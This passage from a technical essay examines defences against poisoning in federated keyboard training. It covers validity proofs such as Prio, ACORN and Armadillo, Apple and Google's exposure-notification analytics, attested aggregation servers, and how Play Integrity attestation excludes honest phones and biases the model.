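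None of these rules works from a sum. The seven values add up to 37.2, but seven values of about 5.3 would give the same sum, and their median would be 5.3 instead of 0.2. Cryptography can in principle compute a median without revealing the values, but this takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that the calculation has to take the same steps whatever the values are, or the steps would reveal something about them. Even comparing two numbers becomes slow. They therefore replace the median and Krum with a simpler test that drops updates pointing in an unusual direction. They prove publicly that the server applied the test correctly, but their server still reads every update.

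As a compromise, a server could also split the 300 phones into 20 groups of 15, use secure aggregation within each group and take the median of the 20 group averages. This would hide each phone among only 15 instead of 300. It would also tolerate fewer attackers, because ten hostile phones in different groups would affect half of the averages.

Even when a server can read every update, its defences may treat unusual users as attackers. Suppose 12 of the 300 phones belong to people who mix Welsh with English. Their updates raise a parameter linked to a Welsh word by 0.5, and everyone else's don't change it. The plain average rises by 0.02. The median doesn't change, and neither does a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 5%, so the keyboard never learns the word. Twelve hostile phones promoting a restaurant would produce the same pattern, so neither rule can distinguish the two groups.

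In an experiment in *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 100 clients trained an image classifier, and 30 of them held pictures of trucks. When the server excluded 25 of these 30, the model became poor at recognising trucks. The server in the experiment was malicious, but an averaging rule that rejected the same clients as outliers would presumably do the same harm.

Robust rules can also fail against attacks designed with them in mind, as Krum apparently did in the tests of Sentinel.

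### Proving that a hidden number is small

A server that uses secure aggregation can't clip updates itself. The phone's app could clip the update before masking it, but an attacker who took over the phone after startup could swap in a larger one. The phone therefore needs to prove that the update it masked is within the clipping limit.

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh invented at Stanford in 2017, uses two servers run by separate organisations. The phone splits each number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. For example, to send the number 1 using arithmetic modulo 97, it might send 60 to one server and 38 to the other. Neither share reveals anything on its own, but they add up to 98, which is 1 modulo 97.

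The phone then has to show that the hidden number is allowed. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) gives a version in which each hidden number $x_i$ must be 0 or 1. This is the same as requiring $x_i(x_i - 1) = 0$. The proof works as follows:

1. The phone constructs a polynomial $f$ that equals $x_i$ at an agreed point $a_i$ for every $i$, and a polynomial $g$ that equals $x_i - 1$ at the same points. It also gives each polynomial a random value at one extra point, to hide the data.
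2. The phone multiplies them to get $h = f \cdot g$. If every number is 0 or 1, $h$ is zero at all the agreed points.
3. The phone sends each server shares of the values needed to reconstruct the polynomials. It doesn't send values of $h$ at the agreed points, because the servers set these to zero themselves.
4. The servers evaluate their shares of $f$, $g$ and $h$ at a random point $r$ and exchange the results. They accept the report if $f(r) \cdot g(r) = h(r)$.

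If a phone sends 1,000 instead of 1, the true product at that point is 999,000, but the servers have set $h$ to zero there. The two sides of the equation are then different polynomials, which can agree at no more than 255 points for a report with 100 numbers. The modulus in Apple and Google's version fits in four bytes, so if it is close to the largest four-byte number, the cheat succeeds less than once in 16 million attempts.

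### Proofs for secure aggregation with one server

Most federated learning projects have one server, so the phone's proof has to work with a single server. In ACORN, the phone sends its masked update with a commitment, a short value that fixes the update without revealing it. The phone then proves that the masked update matches the commitment and that the update is within the limit.

The proof relies on the fact that squares are never negative. Suppose every entry must be a whole number from 0 to $t - 1$. An entry $x$ is in this range exactly when $c = x(t - 1 - x)$ is at least zero. In that case $4c + 1$ is always a sum of three squares, so the phone proves that it has three numbers whose squares add up to $4c + 1$. With $t = 16$ and $x = 5$, $c$ is 50 and $4c + 1$ is 201, which equals $14^2 + 2^2 + 1^2$. With $x = 20$, $4c + 1$ is −399, which can't be a sum of squares because it is negative.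 The phone also has to prove, more loosely, that none of its numbers is large enough to wrap around the modulus. A similar method with four squares limits the length of the whole update.

The phone combines the equations for all its entries into one, which keeps the proof short. Bell and colleagues compare ACORN with two earlier systems. In RoFL, each client sends a separate commitment for every entry. In EIFFeL, which adapts Prio, the clients check one another's updates, which is the servers' job in Prio. The table shows how much data each client sends when 1,000 clients each contribute 262,144 entries.

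| Method | Data per client | What the server does about an invalid update |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 705 KB | Can inspect and remove it. |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 1,030 KB | Doesn't notice it. |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | Abandons the aggregation. |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | Removes it. |
| ACORN-detect | 1,032 KB | Abandons the aggregation. |
| ACORN-robust | 1,350 KB | Removes it. |

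ACORN's proofs add very little data but take a lot of computation. For 262,144 entries of 16 bits each, a client needed about 76 seconds on a laptop, and a Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower on average. In a full training test with a text model of 818,000 parameters, adding proofs raised the time per round from 285 seconds to between 510 and 520 seconds.

At the same rate, proofs for the 1.4 million parameters of Gboard's next-word model would take about 6.6 minutes on the laptop and 20 minutes on the phone. A whole round in Google's 2019 system took two or three minutes. The owner of an idle phone might not notice the extra work, but more phones would drop out before finishing.

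ACORN-detect also gives an attacker an easy way to disrupt training, because the server abandons the round if any phone sends an invalid proof. If 0.1% of phones were compromised and each round used 300 phones, the attacker could stop about 26% of rounds. Attestation that rejected 90% of the compromised phones would reduce that to about 3%.

ACORN-robust avoids this by identifying cheating clients and removing their updates, but it needs more messages. Ma and colleagues calculate that 1,000 clients would typically need 9 to 13 exchanges with the server. Phones drop out at every exchange, so the server has to wait longer each time to avoid losing too many.

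Armadillo, Ma and colleagues' own system, needs three exchanges. Each client encrypts its update and splits the much smaller decryption key among a committee of other clients. After the server rejects updates with invalid proofs, the committee members add up their shares of the remaining keys and help the server decrypt only the total of the remaining updates. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took between 37 and 55 seconds. Ma and colleagues calculated that ACORN-robust would take at least 203 to 341 seconds, but they had to estimate its computing time because nobody had implemented it.

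Armadillo isn't ready for a keyboard model either. The longest update in the tests had about 16,000 entries and took a client 15 seconds on a recent Apple laptop chip. An encrypted entry is 32 bytes, so 1.4 million of them would take about 45 MB.

These systems also depend on most clients being honest. Ma and colleagues chose their settings for a system where at most 5% of clients are corrupt. They assume that every client has a registered key, but registration gives little protection if a script can register ten thousand times. In the earlier example, fake clients filled a quarter of the places, far above 5%. Attestation can help keep the attacker's share within the range for which the proofs hold.

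Even a perfect proof limits only the size of an update, not what the model learns from it. If a phone's owner types forty false sentences about pasta, the phone still produces an update of ordinary size with a valid proof.

### Exposure Notifications Private Analytics

Apple and Google combined anonymity, validity proofs and device checks in Exposure Notifications Private Analytics, a system for computing totals rather than training a model. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the companies' Exposure Notifications system warned people whose phones had been near the phone of somebody who later tested positive. Public health authorities wanted statistics such as the number of warnings displayed, but the companies had promised that nobody would learn who had received a warning. Private Analytics supplied the totals from the reports of people who agreed to take part.

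In the United States, five organisations ran the servers. Apple and Google each received reports from their own phones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit, each held one share of every report. The MITRE Corporation, which runs research centres for the US government, added up their results.

A report went through these steps:

1. The phone recorded its data as a list of zeros and ones. If it had shown two warnings, for example, it put a 1 in the position for that range and a 0 in the others.
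2. It flipped each entry with a small probability, about 1 in 3,000 at the privacy setting in the white paper, so that nobody could be certain of any entry.
3. It split the list into two shares, added the proof that every entry was 0 or 1, and encrypted one part for NIH and the other for ISRG.
4. It sent both encrypted parts to Apple or Google, together with a device attestation.
5. Apple or Google checked the attestation. If the check failed, the server discarded the report.
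6. If the check succeeded, the server removed the phone's IP address and the exact upload time. It gave the report a random identifier and a random point for checking the proof, and forwarded the two parts in batches.
7. NIH and ISRG decrypted their parts, checked the proof together and added up their shares of the valid reports.
8. MITRE confirmed that both had accepted the same reports, combined the two totals and passed the result to the health authority.

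One organisation therefore checked the device before anyone opened the report, but it couldn't read the contents, and the organisations that held the contents never saw the attestation. Privacy Pass divides the work similarly, except that the phone carries a token from one party to the other, whereas Apple and Google forwarded the reports themselves.

Attestation and the validity proof stopped different attacks. A script on a rented computer could produce a valid list of zeros and ones with a valid proof, but it had no attestation, so Apple or Google would discard its report. A compromised phone that passed attestation might try to add a million to a count, but the proof would fail. If the same phone falsely reported one warning, it would pass both checks and the total would be too high by one. For comparison, the flipped entries alone cause a typical error of about 6 in a count from 100,000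 phones.

A phone could do more harm by sending many reports. Apple and Google say the system limits the number of reports from each user, but none of the steps they list enforces such a limit. They also let each company choose its form of attestation. The server that checks the attestation would be the obvious place for a limit, since NIH and ISRG couldn't tell whether two reports came from the same phone.

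NIH and ISRG had to trust Apple and Google to check the phones properly, and users had to trust NIH and ISRG not to combine their shares. Geoghegan (2022) describes the practical difficulties for ISRG in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*. The two organisations' servers ran in different companies' clouds to make it harder for anyone to reassemble the shares, so a program in one cloud needed four exchanges of credentials to read a file in the other. Testing was also difficult because corrupted intermediate results look the same as correct ones, by design. Neither Geoghegan nor the white paper reports how many devices failed attestation or how many proofs were invalid.

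The same arrangement could work for federated learning, with a device check before the servers check proofs about hidden updates. But a phone would have to prove something about more than a million numbers instead of a short list. The limits on those numbers would also be less informative, because a model parameter has no plainly false value, whereas a count of warnings has an obvious maximum for each phone.

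### Aggregation inside an attested server

A trusted execution environment on the server can also inspect updates without disclosing them. Phones encrypt their updates so that only an approved program inside the environment can read them. The program can clip the updates, or compute a median, and release only the result. The phones don't need to produce proofs about their updates.

Here the server attests to the phones, as in Gboard's current system. This protects people's data from a dishonest operator and lets phones confirm that the server applies the defences it claims to. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes a system in which outsiders can inspect all the server software that affects privacy, and says the same framework can be used for machine learning.

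Google designed one such server for training models on Android phones. According to *On-Device Personalization Federated Compute Server*, phones encrypted their updates with a public key and uploaded them. The program that combined the updates then attested itself to separate coordinators, which released the decryption keys only if the program was the approved software. Several organisations could each hold part of a key, so that none could decrypt the updates alone. The program clipped the updates, added noise and released the result.

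The training steps Google lists don't include checking the phone. If nothing else checked it, a script could have joined the training and sent updates of normal size. Clipping would have limited the size of each update but not how many the script sent, which is the problem phone attestation addresses.

A malicious operator can also interfere with an attested program without altering it. Wu and colleagues point out that the operator controls the program's connection to the outside world and can withhold updates from some clients. The operator can also restore an earlier saved state and make the program repeat a step. An operator working with a poisoner could repeat the selection of clients until hostile phones filled the round. Attesting the phones would not prevent this if all the hostile ones had passed.

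Repeating the aggregation can reveal individual updates despite the protected hardware, and the poisoning defence Krum is especially vulnerable because it outputs a single client's update. The operator runs Krum on all the encrypted updates, then again with one missing. If the result changes, the missing update was the one Krum had chosen, and the operator has already seen its contents in the first result. The operator then removes that update for good and repeats the process to expose the next one.

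Wu and colleagues' DIST-FL uses several servers that have protected hardware and keep a shared record. Servers can add to the record but can't erase anything, so an operator can't return a server to an earlier state without the other servers detecting it. Servers also report which updates they have received, which makes it harder for one operator to pretend that some never arrived. Wu and colleagues tested the system with 50 cloud servers in three data centres and up to 3,400 clients, and report that it performed about as well as a single protected server.

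Google's newest design relies less on the hardware. It combines secure aggregation with trusted execution environments, so the encryption should still protect people's data if the hardware fails (Gascón and Raykova, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, 2026). According to a third-party summary, sysdesign-wiki's *Google Research — Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), no server ever reconstructs a person's raw data, even inside the protected hardware, and each phone needs to send only one message. The first planned use, according to the same summary, is in SafetyCore, an Android system that helps protect users from unwanted content. Like the exposure system, the design is for collecting statistics, not training models.

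This extra privacy makes poisoning harder to defend against, because the protected program can't clip an individual contribution or compare it with others if it never has access to it. A training system built this way would presumably need the phones to supply proofs again.

### Combining attestation with update scoring

Attestation can also be one factor in a score for each update, rather than the only test of whether a client may take part. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (Puppala, 2026) proposes this for devices that people add to their cars, such as diagnostic tools. The server scores each update on its length and direction, its effect on a set of test data, the client's past behaviour and how recently the device attested. It accepts updates that score above 0.62, rejects those below 0.45 and gives the rest less weight.

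All the data in the experiment are synthetic, including the attestation times. Puppala generated records for 240 imaginary devices from 12 vendors, and each vendor acted as one client. When 20% of the clients selected for training were hostile, the server accepted 18.7% of hostile updates and 88.9% of honest ones. Hostile updates therefore made up about 5% of those accepted, compared with 20% of those submitted, not counting updates that the server kept with less weight.

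One of the model's tasks was to detect malicious software updates. Under the same attack, it still found 84.2% of them. With a plain average, it found 69.0% according to the paper's results table, but 61.2% according to its text. Puppala doesn't test the score without the attestation times, so their contribution is unknown. About eight clients took part in each round, far fewer than in a system for phones.

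Puppala also says that the system uses secure aggregation, but the server can't measure the length and direction of an update that secure aggregation hides. The paper doesn't explain how the system can hide updates and still score them. One solution would be to calculate the scores inside an attested server, although the program would then have to read every update.

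## Which honest phones are rejected, and who decides?

A training server that requires device integrity rejects phones whose operating system Google hasn't certified, even if they are well protected. If it requires strong integrity, it also rejects ordinary phones that have gone a year without a security update. Google sets the criteria for each label, and the developer chooses which one to require.

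### Honest owners whose phones fail

Several groups of owners can fail the check without doing anything hostile:

- Owners of phones without Google's software. Play Integrity needs the Google Play Store and Google Play services, so these phones can't even request a verdict.
- Users of alternative systems such as GrapheneOS, /e/OS and iodé, which build on Android's open-source code. According to It's FOSS's *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, GrapheneOS doesn't try to fake certification, because the disguise would need constant repair.
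- Owners who have unlocked their bootloader. Android Authority's *Google Play’s latest security change may break many Android apps* (2025) reports that this can already lock them out of banking, medical and restaurant apps.
- Owners of phones without recent updates, if the server requires strong integrity. If the phone's maker has stopped issuing patches, the owner can't fix this.
- People who installed the app from somewhere other than Google Play. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, a study of how Android apps use attestation, note that Google Play doesn't recognise such copies. On Android 13 and later, these phones can't receive the strong label either, however recent their patches.

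The phone in the earlier example passes the device integrity check even though it is 14 months behind on its updates, while a fully updated phone running GrapheneOS fails it.

Google suggests that apps show a dialog to help users fix the cause of a failed verdict. This suits a banking app, whose customers notice when it stops working. Federated training runs in the background, and a keyboard app that uses it keeps working even if the server rejects the phone. The owner is unlikely to notice or complain, so the developer has to record rejections to know how common they are.

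Google estimated how its stricter rules of May 2025 would change each verdict:

| Verdict | New requirement | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Device integrity | Hardware-backed proof that the phone started a verified system | About 0.4% of responses |
| App recognition | None, but it follows the device verdict | About 0.4% of responses |
| Basic integrity | Support for key attestation | About 0.4% fewer |
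| Strong integrity | A security update in the past year | About 14.5% fewer |
| Play licence | Google Play installed or updated the app | About 2.5% fewer |
| Optional signals as a group | Google Play installed or updated the app | About 7% fewer responses include them |

The licence change applies to Android 6 and later, and the other changes apply to Android 13 and later. All the figures are averages across apps. They don't show how many phones failed before the changes, or how many of the phones that newly failed were honest.

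Wrongly refusing honest phones has only a small effect on security, so the main cost is the data that those phones would have supplied.

### What the model loses

Suppose a keyboard has 100,000 honest users, 80,000 with newer phones and 20,000 with older ones. The server requires strong integrity, and it refuses 5% of the newer phones and 50% of the older ones because they lack updates. It admits 76,000 newer phones and 10,000 older ones. Only 14% of all phones fail, but the older phones' share of the training falls from 20% to 11.6%. In a round of 300 phones, an average of 35 are older ones, instead of 60.

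Suppose older phones are common in a region where people call their evening meal "tea". After "what's for", their owners type "tea" 95% of the time and "dinner" 5%. Owners of newer phones type "tea" 40% of the time and "dinner" 60%. Across all users, "tea" accounts for 51%, so a model trained on everyone should suggest it first. Among the admitted phones, "tea" accounts for 46.4%, so a model trained on those phones suggests "dinner".

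For owners of older phones, the first suggestion is now right 5% of the time instead of 95%. Accuracy across all users falls only from 51% to 49%. If the server tests the model on admitted phones alone, "dinner" scores 53.6% and looks like the better suggestion.

Bonawitz and colleagues recognised a similar risk in 2019. Their system ran only on phones with recent Android versions and at least 2 GB of memory, and they named this restriction as a potential source of bias. They expected testing to show whether the resulting model was worse. In the keyboard example, a test could show this only if it included the refused phones and reported each group's accuracy separately.

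Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*, found the same pattern in real data. They used records from more than 50,000 phones in a European capital to train a model that predicts where a phone will go next. They sorted 178 phone models into three tiers by age, price and speed, and measured unfairness as the share of variation in prediction error that tier explained. Leaving out the lowest tier worsened this measure by 16.23% but raised the average error only from 737.3 to 737.7 metres. Giving the tiers equal shares of the training improved the measure by 34.49% and slightly reduced the average error.

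The lowest tier made up 22.1% of phones in the capital, but 40.6% in a similar grouping of the whole country's phones from 2022. Low-tier phones were also somewhat more common in deprived neighbourhoods. A rule that excludes few people in a rich city could therefore exclude far more elsewhere. However, Zanella and colleagues simulated training with three large groups of phones rather than thousands of separate clients. They also excluded phones by tier rather than by attestation verdict, and the two can differ because some cheap phones get regular updates and some expensive ones no longer do.

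Attestation would add to an existing bias. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) found that low-end phones are less likely to deliver their updates, and that phones in frequent use are less likely to check in. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024) links slower phones to their owners' social and economic status, and argues that including them can reduce bias. Data may also differ between phones for technical reasons, and *HeteroSwitch* (2024) warns that a model trained mostly on data from devices with similar hardware and software may be less accurate on other devices.

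### Correcting for refused phones

The server can give more weight to phones from groups that it often refuses. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, separates the chance $a_k$ that phone $k$ is eligible at all from the chance $b_k$ that an eligible phone takes part in a given round. The corrected average is

$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{u_k}{a_k b_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of phones the model is meant to serve, and the sum covers the updates $u_k$ that arrive. In the keyboard example, $a_k$ is 0.95 for newer phones and 0.5 for older ones. Dividing by these numbers makes 76,000 newer phones count as 80,000 and 10,000 older phones count as 20,000, which restores the original balance.

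Correcting only for $b_k$, as most earlier methods do, leaves an error that further training can't remove. For simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, Morishita shows that this error is at most roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\epsilon^2 G^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest relative error in the weights, $G$ measures how much the clients' data pull the model in different directions, and $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss. Rejecting honest phones therefore does the most damage when their owners differ most from everyone else.

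To use this method, the server has to estimate how often it refuses each group. It could log failed verdicts, but phones without Google Play would not appear there. Morishita's fallback is to adjust the weights until the admitted phones match known totals, such as the share of users in each region. In experiments on synthetic data, this removed much of the bias when the totals were accurate but became unreliable when they contained large errors.

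Neither version can help a group if the server refuses all its members, because $a_k$ is then zero and there are no updates to weight. The correction also assumes that the admitted members of a group resemble the refused ones. It gives each older phone about 1.9 times the weight of a newer one, which would help an attacker who bought old phones that pass the check.

A quota avoids that extra weight. Elliott (2024), writing for Google in *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private*, advises developers to have a fallback for users without the strong label. The keyboard's server could reserve 14% of places, or 42 in each round, for phones that have device integrity but lack recent updates. Older phones would then fill an average of 60 places again, and an attacker using unpatched phones could take no more than 42. If the server takes a plain average, 42 is still too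 many, because model replacement needs only one place.

### GrapheneOS against Google

GrapheneOS argues that apps reject its users because it doesn't license Google's apps, not because its system is insecure. Developers could use key attestation to accept the fingerprints GrapheneOS publishes. They would then depend on Google only for the revocation list, and an outage at Google's verdict service would not force them to choose between rejecting everyone and admitting everyone.

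Google's definition of a certified device partly supports this argument. The device must pass hundreds of compatibility tests and follow Android's security rules, but it must also have shipped with Google Play Protect, Google's anti-malware software. An operating system without Google's software can't meet the last condition, however secure it is.

Shawn Willden, who works on Android's hardware-backed security at Google, defended the refusals in an exchange that Android Authority's *Sorry, custom ROM fans* (2024) describes. "If it's not an official OS, we have to assume it's bad," he wrote. He added that his team and some managers liked the idea of certifying independent systems, but that they had too few users to justify the work. Because GrapheneOS has so few users, refusing them would probably change a keyboard model less than refusing everyone with an old phone.

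Google's main argument for a single managed verdict is that Google adjusts the verdicts to new threats, so developers don't have to. Elliott says the 2025 version evaluates about 90% fewer device signals on Google's servers and can respond up to about 80% faster. If a server accepts alternative operating systems directly, its operator has to assess each one and keep the list of fingerprints up to date. GrapheneOS tells developers to add new fingerprints regularly as it supports more phones.

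Elliott also says that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This doesn't show that Play Integrity caused the difference, because the developers who adopt it also tend to take other precautions. MacDonald and Herwig found code that checks for rooted phones in 86.0% of banking apps that call Play Integrity, but in only 51.6% of those that don't.

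Google lets developers decide how to use its verdicts, but its new definitions of them took effect for every developer in May 2025. A training server that required strong integrity began refusing unpatched phones that month, even if nobody had changed its code. Google published a way to keep the old rule, in which the server uses the phone's Android version to decide which label to require.

Accepting either kind of proof seems the best compromise for a training server. It could admit phones that pass Google's device integrity check, and also phones whose key attestation shows a recent patch level and an operating system on the developer's own list. The developer would have to trust a few more organisations to sign safe software, but would gain data from people whom Google's verdict excludes.

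### Dependence on the service

A project that relies on Google's verdict needs Google to keep providing it. MacDonald and Herwig examined 125,421 Android apps in April 2025, three months after Google shut down SafetyNet. Of the banking apps that referred to SafetyNet or its replacement, Play Integrity, 75.8% referred only to SafetyNet. Only nine of the 814 government apps they followed through successive versions had moved from SafetyNet to Play Integrity.

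MacDonald and Herwig infer that the banking apps either didn't need SafetyNet for their main functions or let users in when the check failed. A training server shouldn't let devices in when the check fails, because an attacker could then join with scripts during any outage. It can refuse everyone for a while, since the keyboard still works with the last model. If the attestation service closed permanently, training would stop until the developer built a new check.

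The share of apps that referred to neither service ranged from 86.7% among apps with at least a million downloads to 95.0% among games. Some of the remaining apps may not use the services deliberately, because about a third of those with Play Integrity code had it only in libraries from other companies or from Google itself. The study didn't count direct use of Android key attestation, and many apps have no server to protect, so the figures don't show that developers have rejected attestation. But few developers seem to have much experience of running it.

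Request quotas also make projects dependent on Google. Play Integrity allows 10,000 requests a day by default, and only developers who publish on Google Play can ask for more. An app that avoids Google's store therefore could not use Play Integrity for even a project with 30,000 phones checking in each night.

### Rival schemes and regulators

Some makers of alternative systems want to replace Google's service with their own. Galaxus' *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment* reports that Volla, Murena, iodé and Apostrophy have started UnifiedAttestation, an open-source project in which members test and certify one another's devices. The project had no public timetable at the time of the 2026 report. A training server that accepted these certificates would rely on companies with an interest in approving each other's products.

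GrapheneOS opposes the project because it would replace one gatekeeper with another. According to Hardwareluxx's *Android ohne Google*, GrapheneOS wants banks and public authorities to publish technical security standards, so that independent bodies can certify any device that meets them. A federated learning project could likewise publish its admission rules, but somebody would still have to test the devices.

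The dispute widened in 2026. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* covers the project's complaint that Google and Apple use attestation to shut out competitors, with help from banks and governments. Cybernews' *Google is waging war against us, GrapheneOS says, mentions prison time* reports the project's later accusation that Google is using licensing terms to press phone makers not to work with GrapheneOS. The project calls Play Integrity illegal and says it will take its concerns to US prosecutors. These are allegations, not court findings. Google had not replied to a request for comment when TechRadar's *GrapheneOS blasts Google for ‘anti-competitive behavior’* appeared.

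A GrapheneOS user complained to the European Commission about Play Integrity under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. In its reply, which the user posted in *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*, the Commission promised to take the complaint into account but didn't announce an investigation.

The Commission's formal proceedings over Android, opened in January 2026, concern a different matter: how Google must give outside companies access to Android's features. The draft measures in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026) cover competing AI services. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* analyses the final decision, which Google must carry out by 2027, and criticises the Commission for allowing a kind of discretionary control that the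 Commission had ruled out in an earlier decision on Apple. The criticism concerns the law's "integrity defence", which lets a platform owner restrict access where this is necessary to protect its system. Google would probably use the same defence if the Commission ever challenged its refusal to approve systems like GrapheneOS.
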